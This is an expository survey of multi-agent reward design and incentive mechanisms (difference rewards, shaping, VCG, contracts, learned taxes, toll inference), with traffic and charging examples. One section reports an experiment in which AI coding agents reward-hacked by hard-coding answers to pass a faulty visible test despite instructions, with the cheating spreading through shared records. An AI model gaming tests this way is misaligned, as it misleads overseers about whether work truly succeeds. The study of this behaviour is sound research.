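Wolpert and Tumer avoid the extra simulations. They take the record of what happened, delete the agent's actions and everything these affected, and recalculate the total from what remains, without working out how the other agents would have responded. The designer can also replace the deleted actions with a fixed default, as long as the agent's choices don't affect that default. For example, a junction needs a signal, so the designer could compare its controller with a fixed timing plan. Some agents in teams of language models can't simply be removed either. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*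 (2026) compares the team's result with and without an agent, but needs a different reward for the agent that writes the final answer, because without that agent there is no answer to score.

Wolpert and Tumer tested a rough version of their method on simulated data networks with 5 to 18 routers. When each router sent its packets along the fastest route for those packets, the average delay was up to 32% higher than with difference rewards. One network had the same delays as the roads in Braess's example. With a load equivalent to 4,000 cars, adding the link raised the average delay per packet from 72 to 87 under this selfish routing, but only from 72 to 73 with difference rewards.

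In these comparisons, however, an algorithm that knew the load on every router made about half of the learning routers' decisions. Without it, the learning routers in one of the larger networks did worse than selfish routing. Wolpert and Tumer attribute this to the very simple learning method they used.

Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, provides a more recent test. Four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft fight a simulated fire that spreads at random. The simulator can replay any step with the same random events but without one agent's firefighting. The extra burning in the replay gives that agent's difference reward. Moghaddasi trained agents with four kinds of feedback, using the same learning algorithm and eight training runs for each. The burn score measures how long the land burned, averaged over the map:

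| Feedback | Burn score |
|---|---|
| Team reward | 26.6% |
| Local reward for treating land at or next to the fire | 24.7% |
| Difference reward | 20.9% |
| Credit estimated by a neural network | 27.0% |

The difference reward beat each alternative in all eight pairs of runs. The local reward did worse partly because it credits two agents for treating the same spot, and credits work near the fire even when it saves nothing.

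Both replays need to use the same random events. In a separate test where they used different ones, the variance of the difference reward was 934 times larger. Almost half of the rewards were negative, even though firefighting never increases burning in this simulator.

Designers often lack a simulator that can return to an earlier moment. They usually substitute a neural network, called a critic, that predicts the team's result for each action an agent could take. An agent's credit is the prediction for its actual action minus the average prediction for all its possible actions, weighted by how likely its policy was to choose each one. Moghaddasi's critics explained more than 90% of the variance in the team's results. But the credit calculated from them for individual actions was 9 to 42 times larger than in the replays, and they ranked the 20 possible actions almost identically for hand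 crews, bulldozers and aircraft. In each situation, a critic is trained only on the result of the action the agent took, so it can fit those results closely and still be wrong about the other 19 actions.

The replay in Moghaddasi's difference reward covers only one step, so a crew that clears a strip of ground gets no credit for fire the strip stops later. A traffic signal with a one-step difference reward would not be penalized for a jam it causes two junctions away several minutes later.

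### Shaping and rewards from language models

Agents learn slowly from even a well-chosen reward if it arrives long after the actions that earned it. Designers often add smaller rewards along the way, but these can change what the agents try to achieve. If a controller gets a bonus of 1 whenever its queue goes from long to short, it can keep collecting bonuses by repeatedly letting the queue build up and then clearing it.

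Potential-based shaping leaves the best behaviour unchanged, which makes rewards harder to infer from behaviour but also makes shaping useful here. Agent $i$ again earns an extra $\gamma\,\Phi_i(s') - \Phi_i(s)$ for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, but now the designer chooses the values of $\Phi_i$. Suppose $\Phi_i$ is 1 for a short queue and 0 for a long one, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Clearing the queue then earns an extra 0.9, and letting it build up again earns −1. The −1 comes one step later, so it is discounted to −0.9, and the cycle earns nothing extra in total.

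*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) proves that this kind of shaping leaves the Nash equilibria of a Markov game unchanged, even if every agent has its own $\Phi_i$. As with a single agent, no action can influence the total that shaping adds. The paper also proves that any other extra reward that depends only on the current and next states changes the equilibria of at least some games. According to *MARS-RA* (2026), which cites earlier work, the values that $\Phi_i$ gives to states may even change during training, provided that the shaping uses the value each state had when the agent was there.

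Shaping can't fix a bad reward because it leaves the equilibria unchanged. If local rewards lead controller A to block the ramp in equilibrium, they will still do so after shaping. In a game with several equilibria, shaping may affect which one the agents learn, but it doesn't remove the bad ones.

Language models can help write these extra rewards. In *Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (2025), a language model uses a description of the team's goal to produce rankings for each agent, and these rankings train a potential-based reward for that agent. The agents learned faster and earned higher returns than agents with hand-written individual rewards. In *QLLM* (2025), a language model writes the code that divides credit among the agents.

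Zhao and colleagues use a small language model to balance the objectives at a single simulated junction. In each training run, the model received a written goal and compared about 20,000 pairs of short traffic episodes. It was too uncertain to choose in 44% of cases, and they trained a reward function on the choices it did make. The resulting controller let through about as much traffic as one using the best of nine hand-set weightings, but caused slightly more carbon emissions, about 65 grams per second compared with 60.

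The researchers then varied the goal. When they asked the model to prioritise north–south traffic because of buses, that direction's share of throughput rose from about half to 58%. When they asked it to ensure high throughput there because of possible emergency vehicles, the share rose to 77%. Writing "prioritise" is easier than choosing a weight, but the city can't tell what weight the word implied until after training.

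### Agents that learn to share losses

Difference rewards require a designer who can work out the total without each agent. Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2020), in *D3C*, instead let the agents learn how much of each other's losses to take on. If $f_i$ is the loss of agent $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is the share of it that agent $j$ takes on, then agent $j$ minimises

$$f_j^A = \sum_i A_{ij}\, f_i, \qquad \text{where } A_{ij} \ge 0 \text{ and } \sum_j A_{ij} = 1.$$

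The shares of each loss add up to 1, so sharing never changes the total. The shares can differ between pairs of agents and change during training, unlike in the reward exchange described earlier.

Each agent starts by keeping 99% of its own loss. It then changes its shares slightly at random and keeps the new ones for a random number of training steps. If its loss has risen by then, it moves its shares in the opposite direction. Otherwise it leaves them unchanged. Gemp and colleagues derive this rule from an upper bound on the price of anarchy near the agents' current behaviour.

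In the version of Braess's network used to test D3C, four drivers need 65 minutes without the extra link and 80 minutes with it if they are selfish. Drivers using D3C with exact gradients instead of random trials came close to the optimum on average, even with the link. The results were less stable in Coins, a game in which two agents can take each other's coins. The agents learned to cooperate, went back to taking each other's coins for a while, and then cooperated again.

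In a five-player version of Clean Up, a team reward always led three agents to eat apples while two cleaned the river and earned nothing themselves. D3C agents took turns, and all of them earned something. Unequal rewards would matter if they stood for benefits to residents, but they don't matter among a city's own controllers, since no program suffers from earning less than another. D3C guarantees only that the total loss stays the same when agents share it. Gemp and colleagues prove that the agents reach a Nash equilibrium only under narrow conditions.

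### When agents copy each other's cheating

The designer also has to measure the outcome correctly. If a controller can shorten the measured queue by holding cars where no sensor counts them, the difference reward gives it full credit for doing so. If one agent finds such a trick, others that can see its work may copy it.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents that write software. Each agent received a programming problem with several visible tests, one of which expected a wrong answer. The system accepted code that passed all the visible tests. This is normally a sensible measure of good code, but here an agent could pass only by cheating, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one test. The instructions forbade cheating and required agents to report a task they could not complete.

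When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of their submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Once an accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Catching cheats helped only partly, because other agents could still learn from the rejected ones how to pass the test. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated anyway.

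Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, planted one cheater in each network, and let each agent see the code of six neighbours. Over three rounds on the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% when the honest agents stayed silent, but ended at 12% when they posted warnings. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task. It also depends on the model. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

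The agents in these experiments were already trained, and they responded to what they read rather than learning from a reward. Ordinary signal controllers don't read each other's code, so the results apply most directly to cities that let language models write or adjust signal timings using a shared record.

Vaid suggests accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and getting warnings to the team before the system accepts a cheat. 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% after the same warning about an accepted cheat. A city could similarly check new signal timings against data the controllers don't have, such as travel times recorded by vehicles, before sharing the timings with other junctions.

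## How can independent agents be given reasons to serve the collective?

A city can influence commuters only by changing what each choice costs or pays, because it cannot program them to maximize a difference reward. The classic way to do this is the congestion toll described earlier, which charges each driver for $x\,\ell'(x)$, the delay they cause the others. In the example of the two roads into town, the toll on road B is worth 30 minutes of a driver's time when traffic splits evenly. A trip on B then takes 30 minutes and carries a toll worth another 30, which equals the 60-minute trip on road A, so no driver gains by switching.

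However, the toll alone doesn't make drivers better off. Everyone spent 60 minutes on road B before the toll. Now drivers who use B pay a toll worth as much as the time they save, and the others still travel for 60 minutes. The city collects the whole saving, worth an average of 15 minutes per driver, as revenue.

### Who gains from a toll

To set a toll equivalent to 30 minutes, the city has to know how much drivers value a minute, which varies from driver to driver. Suppose half of them would pay $0.60 to save a minute and the other half, who earn less, would pay $0.20. Saving 30 minutes is worth $18 to the first group and $6 to the second, so any toll between $6 and $18 puts the first group on road B and the second on road A. The city therefore needs only a rough idea of these values to get the best split.

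If the toll is $16, the better-paid drivers are $2 better off, while the others still drive for 60 minutes and gain nothing. This is the usual fairness objection to tolls, that people with money buy the faster trip. It is consistent with the earlier finding in *Wealth Inequality and the Price of Anarchy* that tolls increase inequality when everyone has the same choice of routes.

The usual reply is that the city can return the revenue. Half of the drivers pay $16, so an equal refund gives every driver $8. The better-paid drivers are then $10 better off than before the toll, and the others are $8 better off. The refund must not depend on the route, because a driver who got back exactly what they paid would have no reason to avoid road B.

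An equal refund still doesn't protect everyone. A low-paid driver who can't use road A because they work on road B saves time worth $6, pays $16 and gets back $8, which leaves them $2 worse off. The refund also doesn't satisfy people who object on principle to giving the faster road to those who can pay.

### Paying according to reports

A toll depends only on actions the city can observe. To decide who gets a public charging slot, the city also has to know how much each household wants it, and households may exaggerate. The rules for such decisions form a mechanism, which economists judge by three properties:

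- It is incentive compatible if no agent can gain by misreporting. In the strongest version, telling the truth is best whatever the others report.
- It is individually rational if nobody who takes part truthfully ends up worse off than by staying out.
- It is budget balanced if all payments add up to zero, so that no money enters or leaves the group.

Without payments, incentive compatibility is very hard to achieve. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) restates a theorem that Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s. If at least three options can win, every voting rule without chance or payments either gives one person all the power or sometimes rewards a voter for lying.

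Payments make it easy to allocate a single charging slot. Each household submits a bid, and the highest bidder gets the slot but pays the second-highest bid. A household's bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays, so its best bid is always what the slot is worth to it. Suppose a household values the slot at $10 and the highest competing bid is $7. Any bid above $7 wins the slot for $7, so bidding more than $10 gains nothing, while a bid below $7 loses a slot worth $3 more than its price. If the household valued the slot at only $5, bidding $8 would win it at a loss of $2.

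The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism extends this to any set of options:

1. Every agent reports what each option is worth to it.
2. The planner chooses the option $o^*$ with the highest total reported value.
3. Each agent pays for the loss its presence causes the others.

If $v_j(o)$ is the value that agent $j$ reports for option $o$, the payment of agent $i$ is

$$t_i = \max_{o} \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(o) \;-\; \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(o^*).$$

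In an example adapted from Garrido-Merchán, with charging slots replacing the original items, three households want two one-hour slots. One can use only the first hour, another only the second, and the third has a van that needs both. Giving the first two households one hour each is worth $11 in total, compared with $9 for giving both hours to the van's owner.

| Household | Value | Best total for the others without it | Total for the others with it | Payment |
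|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | $6 | $9 | $5 | $4 |
| Second hour | $5 | $9 | $6 | $3 |
| Both hours (van) | $9 | $11 | $11 | $0 |

Truth-telling is optimal for the same reason that the difference reward works. The first sum in the formula does not depend on what agent $i$ reports. The rest of the agent's payoff is its own true value for the chosen option plus the values everyone else reports. If agent $i$ reports truthfully, the planner chooses the option that maximises this sum, so no other report can do better. As Garrido-Merchán points out, the VCG payment and the difference reward are constructed in the same way. One difference is that the VCG payment lets the others reorganise when an agent is absent, whereas the difference reward described earlier keeps their actions fixed.

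### Where the VCG mechanism fails

The payments in this example total $7, which has to leave the group. If the operator gave it back in a way that depended on the reports, households could again gain by misreporting. In other cases the mechanism loses money. Suppose one household already owns a slot that it values at $4, and a neighbour values it at $10. The neighbour should get the slot and pays $4, the value the owner gives up. The owner's presence makes the neighbour $10 better off, so the owner receives $10 under the formula, and someone else has to supply the $6 that the neighbour's payment doesn't cover.

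The guarantee of honesty also applies only to agents acting alone. If the two single-slot households agree to report $9 each, they still win. Removing either one would not change the total reported value the others could get, so both pay nothing. This would also work if the hours were worth only $2 to each household, and the van's owner would then lose a charge worth $9 to two households that value theirs at $4 combined.

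The best allocation can also be hard to compute. With 20 slots and 50 households, there are about $10^{34}$ ways to allocate the slots. When people value combinations of slots, finding the best allocation is NP-hard in general, and to calculate the payments the planner has to solve the problem again for each winner, with that winner left out. A planner who settles for an approximate solution may also lose the guarantee of honest reporting, because it depends on choosing the best allocation.

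Finally, VCG measures value by willingness to pay. If a rich household would pay $10 to charge its car and a poor household would pay $5, the rich household's charge counts for more, even if the poor household needs its car to get to work. Even when both households report these amounts truthfully, the planner still has to compare one person's reward with another's.

### Agents that learn to pay each other

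Agents could also pay each other without a planner. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, gave each agent a second neural network that decides how much reward to hand to every other agent, depending on what that agent does. Ordinary reinforcement learning handles this badly, because a payment changes the recipient's behaviour only after the recipient has learned from it, often many episodes later. The method therefore models the recipient's learning directly:

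1. All agents play an episode and update their policies, using their own rewards plus the payments they received.
2. They play again with the updated policies.
3. Each agent adjusts its payments in the direction that would have raised its own reward in the new episode, minus the cost of paying.

The researchers tested this in a game where one agent can earn 10 by leaving through a door, but only if another agent pulls a lever and loses 1. The best possible total is 9. Agents that could not pay each other ended with a negative total. Agents that treated paying as one more action sometimes solved the game, but their results varied widely between runs. Agents using the new method consistently came close to 9. In a version with three agents, two of them lever-pullers, they also came close to the best possible total of 8. In a two-player version of Clean Up, one agent learned to clean the river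 while the other collected nearly all the apples and paid the cleaner.

An agent can also use this ability to exploit others. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other player loses 3. When both agents used the method, they learned to cooperate. But an agent paired with an ordinary learner gave it incentives to cooperate while defecting itself, for a combined loss of about 3 instead of 2. Yang and colleagues leave open how to prevent such misuse. Their agents also can't refuse an incentive, and they need to observe or estimate each other's rewards.

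### Contracts

Nothing obliges these agents to keep transferring reward to others. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) therefore lets agents sign binding contracts before the game begins. One agent proposes a rule that transfers reward between agents depending on the state and their actions, and the rule takes effect only if everyone accepts. Agents can still choose any action, but the contract changes the reward they receive for it.

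In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a contract could require anyone who defects to pay the other player 1.5. Against a cooperator, a player would then lose 1.5 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. Against a defector, the player would lose 2 by defecting and 1.5 by cooperating. Cooperating is always better under the contract, so both players would cooperate and lose 1 each. They have reason to sign because without it they would both defect and lose 2 each.

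Contracts also help when only one side would gain from cooperation. Suppose two towns own junctions A and B. Holding the 6 cars at A spares B a queue of 12, so if each waiting car costs its town $1, town B can offer town A anything between $6 and $12 to hold them. Together the towns gain $6, and the price determines how they split it. In the model of Christoffersen and colleagues, the agent that proposes the contract takes the whole gain. If town B proposed, it would offer $6, leaving town A no better off, and if town A proposed, it would ask for $12.

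Their main theorem covers all Markov games in which everyone sees the full state. If agents can propose sufficiently detailed contracts, every equilibrium in which they also act rationally after each possible proposal gives the highest total reward. In general, such a contract needs a separate payment for every state and joint action. When the next state always reveals who deviated, the number of payments falls to at most the square of the number of states, but for the four signals with their 43 million joint states, that limit is still nearly 2 quadrillion. Useful contracts have to be much simpler, such as a fixed payment for each stretch of river cleaned.

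Christoffersen and colleagues tested simple contracts with groups of two, four and eight agents, in games that included Clean Up and a simulated traffic merge. In Clean Up and Commons Harvest, their training method did about as well as, or better than, a single controller trained to choose every agent's actions. Contracts that dictate actions instead of payments are harder to write. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* notes that agents might have to specify a joint action for every possible state, and in Clean Up someone would first have to program what "clean the river" means.

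Language models can now negotiate such agreements in ordinary language. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had pairs of identical models cross a board of coloured squares. Each player holds chips of mostly one colour and needs a matching chip to enter a square, so players often depend on each other. A player can promise to supply chips for a partner's later moves, but can break that promise. The researchers then added three kinds of contract. One was converted into code that transferred chips automatically, one stayed in plain language for a separate model to interpret at every turn, and one shared out points at the end of the game.

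Wyse and colleagues tested six models on 80 boards. Without contracts, the models did poorly when only one player needed help, because the other could finish alone and had little reason to trade. Contracts improved cooperation more than ordinary trading did. The players had at most eight turns to agree and faced a partner with the same abilities, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a household's agent would bargain with a stronger one that works for a power company.

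### Learned taxes

A planner can also learn which incentives to set by trial and error in a simulation. In a first version, *The AI Economist* (2020), a learned tax policy raised equality by 47% compared with no taxes and lowered productivity by 11%. Zheng, Trott and colleagues developed the method further in *The AI Economist* (2021). In their simulation, four or ten agents gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses over ten tax years. At the start of each year, a planner sets the tax rate for each income bracket, and the revenue is returned to the agents in equal shares. The agents and the planner both learn, which makes training unstable because each keeps changing the problem the other has to solve. The researchers therefore exposed the agents to random taxes before the planner began to optimise.

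They compared the result with a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. In a simple economy where each agent makes a single decision, and the formula is known to be optimal, the planner arrived at nearly the same taxes. In the richer economy it did better:

| Planner's objective | Gain over Saez taxes, 4 agents | Gain over Saez taxes, 10 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average utility, giving more weight to low earners | 8% | 2% |
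| Equality times productivity | 12% | 8.6% |

The formula did worse because it assumes that agents don't affect each other. When the planner raised the tax on high incomes, the most skilled builder bought less wood and stone. Prices fell, and so did the incomes of the poorest agents, although they paid none of that tax. The formula also requires an estimate of how strongly incomes respond to taxes. A standard regression on the simulated data put this at 0.87, but the formula produced the best results with a value of about 3. As with the commuters and the bus line, an accurate record of individual behaviour led to a poor forecast because it left out the interactions.

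The agents also learned to avoid taxes. The planner's rates were highest for middle incomes and lower above them, so high earners could pay less by earning unevenly. Suppose the tax is 40% on the first 100 coins a year and 10% on anything above that. Someone who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 80 in total, but someone who earns 200 in one year and nothing in the next pays only 50. High earners in the simulation moved income between years to do this, but they didn't under a schedule modelled on US federal taxes, where rates rise with income. The planner still did better than the alternatives because it had learned its rates with agents who were avoiding taxes.

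Zheng and colleagues say the results are not ready for real policy. They also could not explain why the planner chose its tax rates, which would make such a tax hard to defend to the people paying it. According to Garrido-Merchán's overview, learned mechanisms, unlike VCG, have no exact guarantee.

### Leaving nobody worse off

Tolls can leave some people worse off, and VCG doesn't balance its budget. *Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems* (Yan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) examines when a planner can avoid both problems and still reach the best outcome. In its model, the planner only moves money between agents, aiming to lead them to a new Nash equilibrium where nobody is worse off than before and no further change could help one agent without hurting another.

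Yan and colleagues prove that with three or more agents, the planner can reach an outcome if and only if it does not lower the total of all agents' payoffs, each counted equally. This holds even if the planner's own objective weights some agents more than others. With only two agents, the planner may have to accept less, because whatever one pays the other receives, so the planner can't adjust their incentives separately.

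If agent $i$ has a payoff of $u_i$ now and $u_i'$ at the new equilibrium, before any payment, and $U$ and $U'$ are the totals, the planner gives it

$$y_i = (u_i - u_i') + \eta_i\,(U' - U).$$

The first part of the payment compensates the agent for its loss or takes away its gain. The second gives it a share $\eta_i$ of the overall gain, and the shares add up to 1. For example, suppose the three residents start with traffic plan B, which gives each of them 5, and the city wants to adopt plan A, which gives them 9, 9 and 1, where these numbers are amounts of money. Plan A raises the total by 4. With equal shares, the first two residents each pay about 2.67 and the third receives about 5.33. All three end up with about 6.33, so plan A with payments is better for everyone than plan B.

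The paper also describes an "agent priority paradox." Suppose the city cares mostly about the third resident and finds a plan that gives the three residents payoffs of 1, 1 and 13. The total is again 15, so there is no gain to share. Compensation returns everyone to 5, and giving the third resident priority has helped nobody. The paradox arises because the city's objective counts payoffs before compensation. If the city cared about the third resident's final payoff, it could choose plan A and give that resident the whole gain, leaving them with 9.

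In a simulation of 86 firms with research partnerships, some firms lost from the change itself, but payments from the other firms more than covered their losses. Who is protected from losses depends on who counts as an agent. In another simulation, four competing firms moved to a new equilibrium that left none of them worse off and improved the planner's weighted objective. Their prices rose by between 8% and 30%, but customers were not compensated because they were not part of the model.

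The guarantee applies once the agents have settled into the new equilibrium, and some may lose money on the way there. It also requires smooth payoff functions with diminishing returns. The most restrictive assumption for a city is that the planner knows everyone's payoffs, which it needs to calculate each agent's compensation, and drivers would exaggerate their losses if they could. Yan and colleagues acknowledge earlier proofs that, in some games with private information, no mechanism can combine efficiency, voluntary participation and a balanced budget.

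### When more cooperation is not better

Planners often judge an incentive by how many people cooperate and how little it costs. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) shows that the incentive that does best on either measure can fail to maximise welfare, defined as everyone's payoffs minus what the institution spends. In one of the paper's games, cooperating costs a player $c$ and gives another player $b$. The institution spends $\theta$ on each cooperator, who receives $a\theta$. If $a$ is 0.8, 20 cents of every dollar spent is lost to administration.

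A simplified calculation for a large population shows the problem. Cooperating pays once $a\theta$ exceeds $c$, so the cheapest reward that works is about $c/a$. Each cooperator then adds $b - c$ to the group's payoffs, while $(1-a)\theta$ is lost in administration, for a net gain of

$$b - c - (1-a)\,\frac{c}{a} = b - \frac{c}{a}.$$

With $b = 2$ and $c = 1$, this is 0.75 per person if 80% of the money arrives and zero if 50% arrives. If only 40% arrives, the programme can achieve full cooperation at the lowest cost and still leave people worse off than if nobody had cooperated. Nguyen and colleagues prove a related result for their full model, in which players copy others who do better: when some of the money is lost, the best reward is either zero or close to the amount that just cancels the temptation to defect.

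When a reward is worth more to people than it costs to provide, as a bus pass for otherwise empty seats might be, larger rewards tend to raise welfare. But a planner who minimises cost would stop at the smallest reward that meets the target for cooperation.

Nguyen and colleagues also compare rewards with punishments. If both are equally effective, their formula favours rewards in a population of 100 whenever at least 9% of the money spent has an effect. This result depends on how they count welfare. Their total includes only the period in which cooperators and defectors coexist, so it omits any later period in which everyone cooperates, when the threat of punishment costs nothing but the institution has to keep paying rewards. The model also treats whatever a punished player loses as a loss to society. That is reasonable for a suspended driving licence, but a fine or a toll gives the city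 money that it can return.

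## What happens when inferred rewards are used to set incentives?

To set a toll, price a contract or compensate someone for a loss, a planner has to know something about what people want, and a city usually has to infer this from their behaviour. Once the inference sets an incentive, people behave differently, and their new behaviour becomes the data for the next inference. The process is a loop:

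1. Observe how people behave under the present rules.
2. Infer rewards that explain this behaviour.
3. Choose the incentive that would be best if the inference were right.
4. Wait for people to adjust, then start again.

### Correcting a toll

In the earlier example of two roads into town, road A takes 60 minutes and road B takes 60 minutes times its share of drivers. The city wants drivers to split evenly, which requires a toll on B equivalent to 30 minutes of travel. While both roads are free, the city can't infer from drivers' choices how much money a minute is worth to them, so it looks at bus passengers. About half of them pay $2 extra for an express bus that saves 10 minutes. The city infers that a minute is worth $0.20 and sets the toll at $6.

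But drivers value a minute at $0.40, so they leave road B only until its travel time falls to 45 minutes, and 75% of them stay on it instead of the expected 50%. The city can use this result to correct its estimate. Drivers are now indifferent between the two roads, so saving 15 minutes must be worth $6 to them, or $0.40 a minute. The city raises the toll to $12 and gets the even split.

One correction is enough here only because all drivers are alike. If their values are spread evenly between $0.20 and $0.60, each observation reveals only the value of the driver who is indifferent at the current toll. Repeating the calculation raises the toll from $6 to $9.71 and then $11.20, and the share on road B falls from 69% to 57% and then 52%.

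The city also has to wait for drivers to adjust to a toll before inferring how much they value their time. Suppose all drivers value a minute at $0.40, but 90% are still on road B a week after the $6 toll starts, because most have not yet reconsidered their route. Road B then saves only 6 minutes, so the city would infer that they value a minute at $1. The resulting toll of $30 would eventually empty the road.

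### Estimating payments, then steering

Some recent methods are designed for people who are still learning. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) proposes a two-phase mechanism for a principal, who offers payments, and an agent, whose actions affect both. It extends the method in *Learning to Mitigate Externalities* (Scheid, Capitaine and colleagues, 2024) to situations that change over time.

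In the first phase, the principal estimates the smallest payment that would get the agent to take each action $a$ in each state $s$. If $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent can expect after taking that action, without any payments, the smallest payment is

$$\tau^*(s,a) = \max_{a'} Q(s,a') - Q(s,a).$$

The principal finds the agent's cost by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. Suppose town B wants town A to hold its cars at junction A. This costs town A $6 each time, but town B knows only that the cost is at most $10. Town B offers $5 for a week, and town A mostly releases its cars. It then offers $7.50 for a week, and town A mostly holds them. After offering $6.25 and then $5.63 for a week each, town B knows the cost lies between those two amounts.

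In the second phase, the principal subtracts the estimated payments from its own rewards and uses reinforcement learning to find the best plan. Each payment covers only what the agent gives up, so the plan that is best for the principal after paying is also best for the two together. The principal keeps the whole gain, as town B did when it proposed the contract.

Helou's main theorem limits how far total welfare falls short of the best possible over $T$ episodes. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the shortfall is at most of order

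$$T^{b} + T^{p} + T^{q}.$$

Here $T^b$ is the number of episodes for which the principal tests each offer, and $p$ and $q$ describe how quickly the losses from the principal's and the agent's learning add up. All three exponents are below 1, so the average shortfall per episode tends to zero. With $b = 0.75$ and $p = q = 0.5$, halving this shortfall takes about 16 times as many episodes.

The proof needs an agent that responds well to each offer while the principal is testing it. Scheid and colleagues assume this explicitly. Helou's stated condition is weaker, because it compares the agent with the policy that would be best for it without payments. If town A ignored every offer and always released its cars, it would meet this condition, but town B would learn nothing about town A's costs. The theorem also requires the agent to visit every state often during each test, which is unrealistic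 for a system as large as the four signals.

The search takes a long time even when states don't change. Scheid and colleagues simulated a game with 10 actions and 5 million rounds. In a game of that size, the search would take about 6.3 million rounds with the settings they recommend in one of their results.

In Helou's simulation, an agent chooses between a fast, polluting route, a slower one and a costly detour that reduces pollution. A fixed subsidy for the detour raised welfare and lowered pollution. This shows that a well-chosen payment helps, but the simulation doesn't test the two-phase mechanism, so it doesn't show that the principal could have found that payment by searching.

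With several agents, past payments become a bigger problem. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* that halving the range can fail because learners still respond to what they were paid earlier. Their principal instead keeps adjusting payments to make the agent's preferred actions less attractive. Once the agent is indifferent between actions, the payments offset the differences in its own rewards. If it is paid $2 more for one action than for another, it must value the first action $2 less.

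*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) reduces the number of rounds this takes. For $n$ agents with $M$ joint actions and a permitted error of $\varepsilon$, its bound is of order $Mn^3/\varepsilon^2$. For four delivery companies with four routes each and an error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, this is about 1.6 million rounds, ignoring constants, or almost 4,500 years if the city changes its payments once a day.

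Their method also steers agents towards the planner's preferred outcome while average payments shrink to zero. Payments can shrink because the method is limited to outcomes where, even without payments, nobody gains by ignoring the planner's recommendation. An even split between our two roads doesn't meet this condition, so keeping drivers evenly split would require a permanent toll.

### Inferring traits with a social world model

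A planner could do most of its experimenting in a simulator. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning*, train one that takes account of differences between agents. They assume that each agent has a fixed trait, such as a skill or a preference, that the planner can't see. Training repeats four steps:

1. Try the current incentives on the agents and record what happens.
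2. Infer each agent's trait from the complete recordings, and train the simulator to use these traits to predict how the agents respond to incentives.
3. Train a second network to guess the same traits from the beginning of a recording, since a real planner has to act before it has seen everything.
4. Improve the planner's policy using both real and simulated recordings.

Nobody tells the system the true traits. It looks for traits that make its predictions more accurate.

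In one test, the planner placed five facilities on a 7 by 7 grid for 32 simulated residents. Their hidden traits affected how distance and crowding influenced their visits, and more visits earned the planner a higher reward. The researchers compared the method with two others that learn a simulator, MBPO and Dreamer, and one that doesn't, PPO:

| Method | Final reward | Training steps to reach a reward of 6.43 |
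|---|---|---|
| PPO | 6.55 ± 0.03 | 353,600 |
| MBPO | 6.43 ± 0.04 | 433,600 |
| Dreamer | 6.57 ± 0.06 | 300,800 |
| Social world model | 6.62 ± 0.06 | 274,667 |

The final reward was only about 1% higher than with PPO, and the improvement over Dreamer was smaller than the spread between the three training runs. The method needed 9% fewer training steps than Dreamer and 22% fewer than PPO, but its 274,667 steps are still far more than a city could try on real residents.

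The second test involved four agents that each produced one kind of resource and could store only a different kind. The planner regrouped them into teams every ten steps without knowing who produced what. The third test used the simulated economy from *The AI Economist*, where the planner set taxes without knowing how skilled the agents were at building. There, the new method matched PPO's productivity and achieved clearly more equality, while MBPO raised equality but made the economy much less productive.

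The team test also showed that the simulator could predict agents well without inferring their traits correctly. Late in an episode, it could predict what agents would do from their recent movements, so inferring their types did little to improve its predictions. When Zhang and colleagues trained the trait network only on the opening moments, where positions revealed almost nothing, it identified the types more accurately. A city would face the same problem with commuters, whose habits make them easy to predict until a new incentive changes their routine.

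### Acting to mislead the planner

If town A knows how town B searches for a price, it can earn more by refusing good offers. Suppose town B tests one offer a day for four weeks. If town A responds honestly, it earns $12.25 above its costs during the search and then $0.25 a day, because town B settles on a price of $6.25. If town A refuses every offer, it earns nothing during the search, but town B concludes that town A's cost must be close to $10 and offers $10 from then on. Town A then earns $4 a day and makes up for the forgone earnings in four days.

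In this case, misleading behaviour only shifts money from one town to the other. But if town A made its costs look higher than the $12 that town B saves, the towns would not reach an agreement and both would lose. *Learning to Lead* (Wu, Zhong and Yang, 2025) studies an agent that plans ahead in this way and can distort both its actions and its reports about itself. The principal therefore can't read the agent's preferences directly from the data.

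People can also mislead a machine that learns from their demonstrations. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) models a machine that assists several people without knowing what they want. Each person first shows the machine what to do. The machine then infers their rewards and acts to maximise a social objective, such as the sum of those rewards. Each person may therefore gain by exaggerating their preferences, whereas someone who was the only person assisted would want the machine to infer their reward correctly.

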